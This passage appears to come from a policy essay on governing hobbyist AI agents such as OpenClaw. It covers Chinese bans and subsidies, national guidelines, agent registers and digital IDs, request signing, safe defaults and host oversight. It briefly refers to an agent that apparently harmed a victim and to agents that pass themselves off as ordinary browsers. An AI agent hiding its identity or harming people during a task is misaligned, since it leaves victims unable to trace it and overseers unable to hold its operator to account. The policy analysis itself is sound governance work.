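| Nobody | The AI Agent Index | Help the hobbyist choose a product |

#### China's limits and subsidies

In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). ThePrint's fuller version, *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), reports that the rules varied: some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, while other notices only required prior approval. The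 details come from anonymous sources, and the two government bodies that Bloomberg asked did not immediately reply.

Local governments were encouraging everyone else to use OpenClaw. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) reports that six districts drafted subsidies for OpenClaw projects within a week, offering up to 20 million yuan (nearly $3 million) per recipient. On 14 March, three days after the Bloomberg story, Moonshot's engineers installed OpenClaw for free at an event held by Shenzhen's Longgang district, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*. These policies may be consistent, because an agent at a state bank can expose far more than one at a start-up, and an employer can enforce a ban on its own computers. But free installation gives agents to people who may not know how to secure them.

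National guidelines in May took a similar approach. In sensitive sectors, they provide for registration with the authorities, testing and product recalls, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. For everyday office work and entertainment, they rely mainly on self-assessment, platforms and industry rules. The guidelines also aim to make agents easier to develop. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a voluntary agreement on agent security and user protection in November, but hobbyists working alone have not signed it.

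#### Public registers

A register can list either products or the individual agents that people run. The AI Agent Index lists products. Its first edition covered 67 agents, and fewer than 10% of their developers reported safety evaluations by outsiders. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) suggests that public institutions keep their own index. Such an index could pressure companies and help buyers compare products, but it would not show who is running an agent or how they have set it up. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index stopped at the end of that year and does not include OpenClaw, which became popular a few weeks later.

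China is moving towards a register of AI agents. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that a national standard published in June sets out a single identity system for agents. These identities could help a victim trace an agent like MJ Rathbun to its operator, but operators who want to stay anonymous have a strong reason not to register.

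Websites could enforce registration by blocking agents that don't identify themselves. ChatGPT Agent already signs each request it sends, and the website can check the signature. But it was the only one of the 30 agents in the 2025 Index that did this, and six others identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. A website that blocked unsigned agents would probably still let those six in, because their requests would look like they came from people.

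#### Safe defaults

Requiring the framework's developer to ship safe defaults would protect even owners whom nobody can identify, because the settings come with the download. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, gives a reason for such a duty, concluding that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents but that developers need stronger incentives to use them. For OpenClaw, the duty might mean turning on the sandbox by default and requiring approval before the agent deletes files or contacts strangers.

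A duty to turn protections on by default would help novices most. A builder in a hurry could turn them off, and an attacker certainly would. The duty would also be harder to enforce against a free project with hundreds of contributors than against a company, because anyone could publish a copy with the protections off. Most beginners would probably still install the official version, so the duty could prevent many accidents even if it stopped few attacks.

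#### Hosts

Companies that host models or rent out computers have more control over a determined hobbyist. Kapoor and colleagues point out that services dedicated to running open models know which models their customers use, so developers could work with these services to detect misuse. A hobbyist who wants to use one of the largest open-weight models usually needs an account with such a service or a rented machine. The host can close that account without knowing the person's real name, but it can't stop them from running a smaller, less capable model on their own computer.
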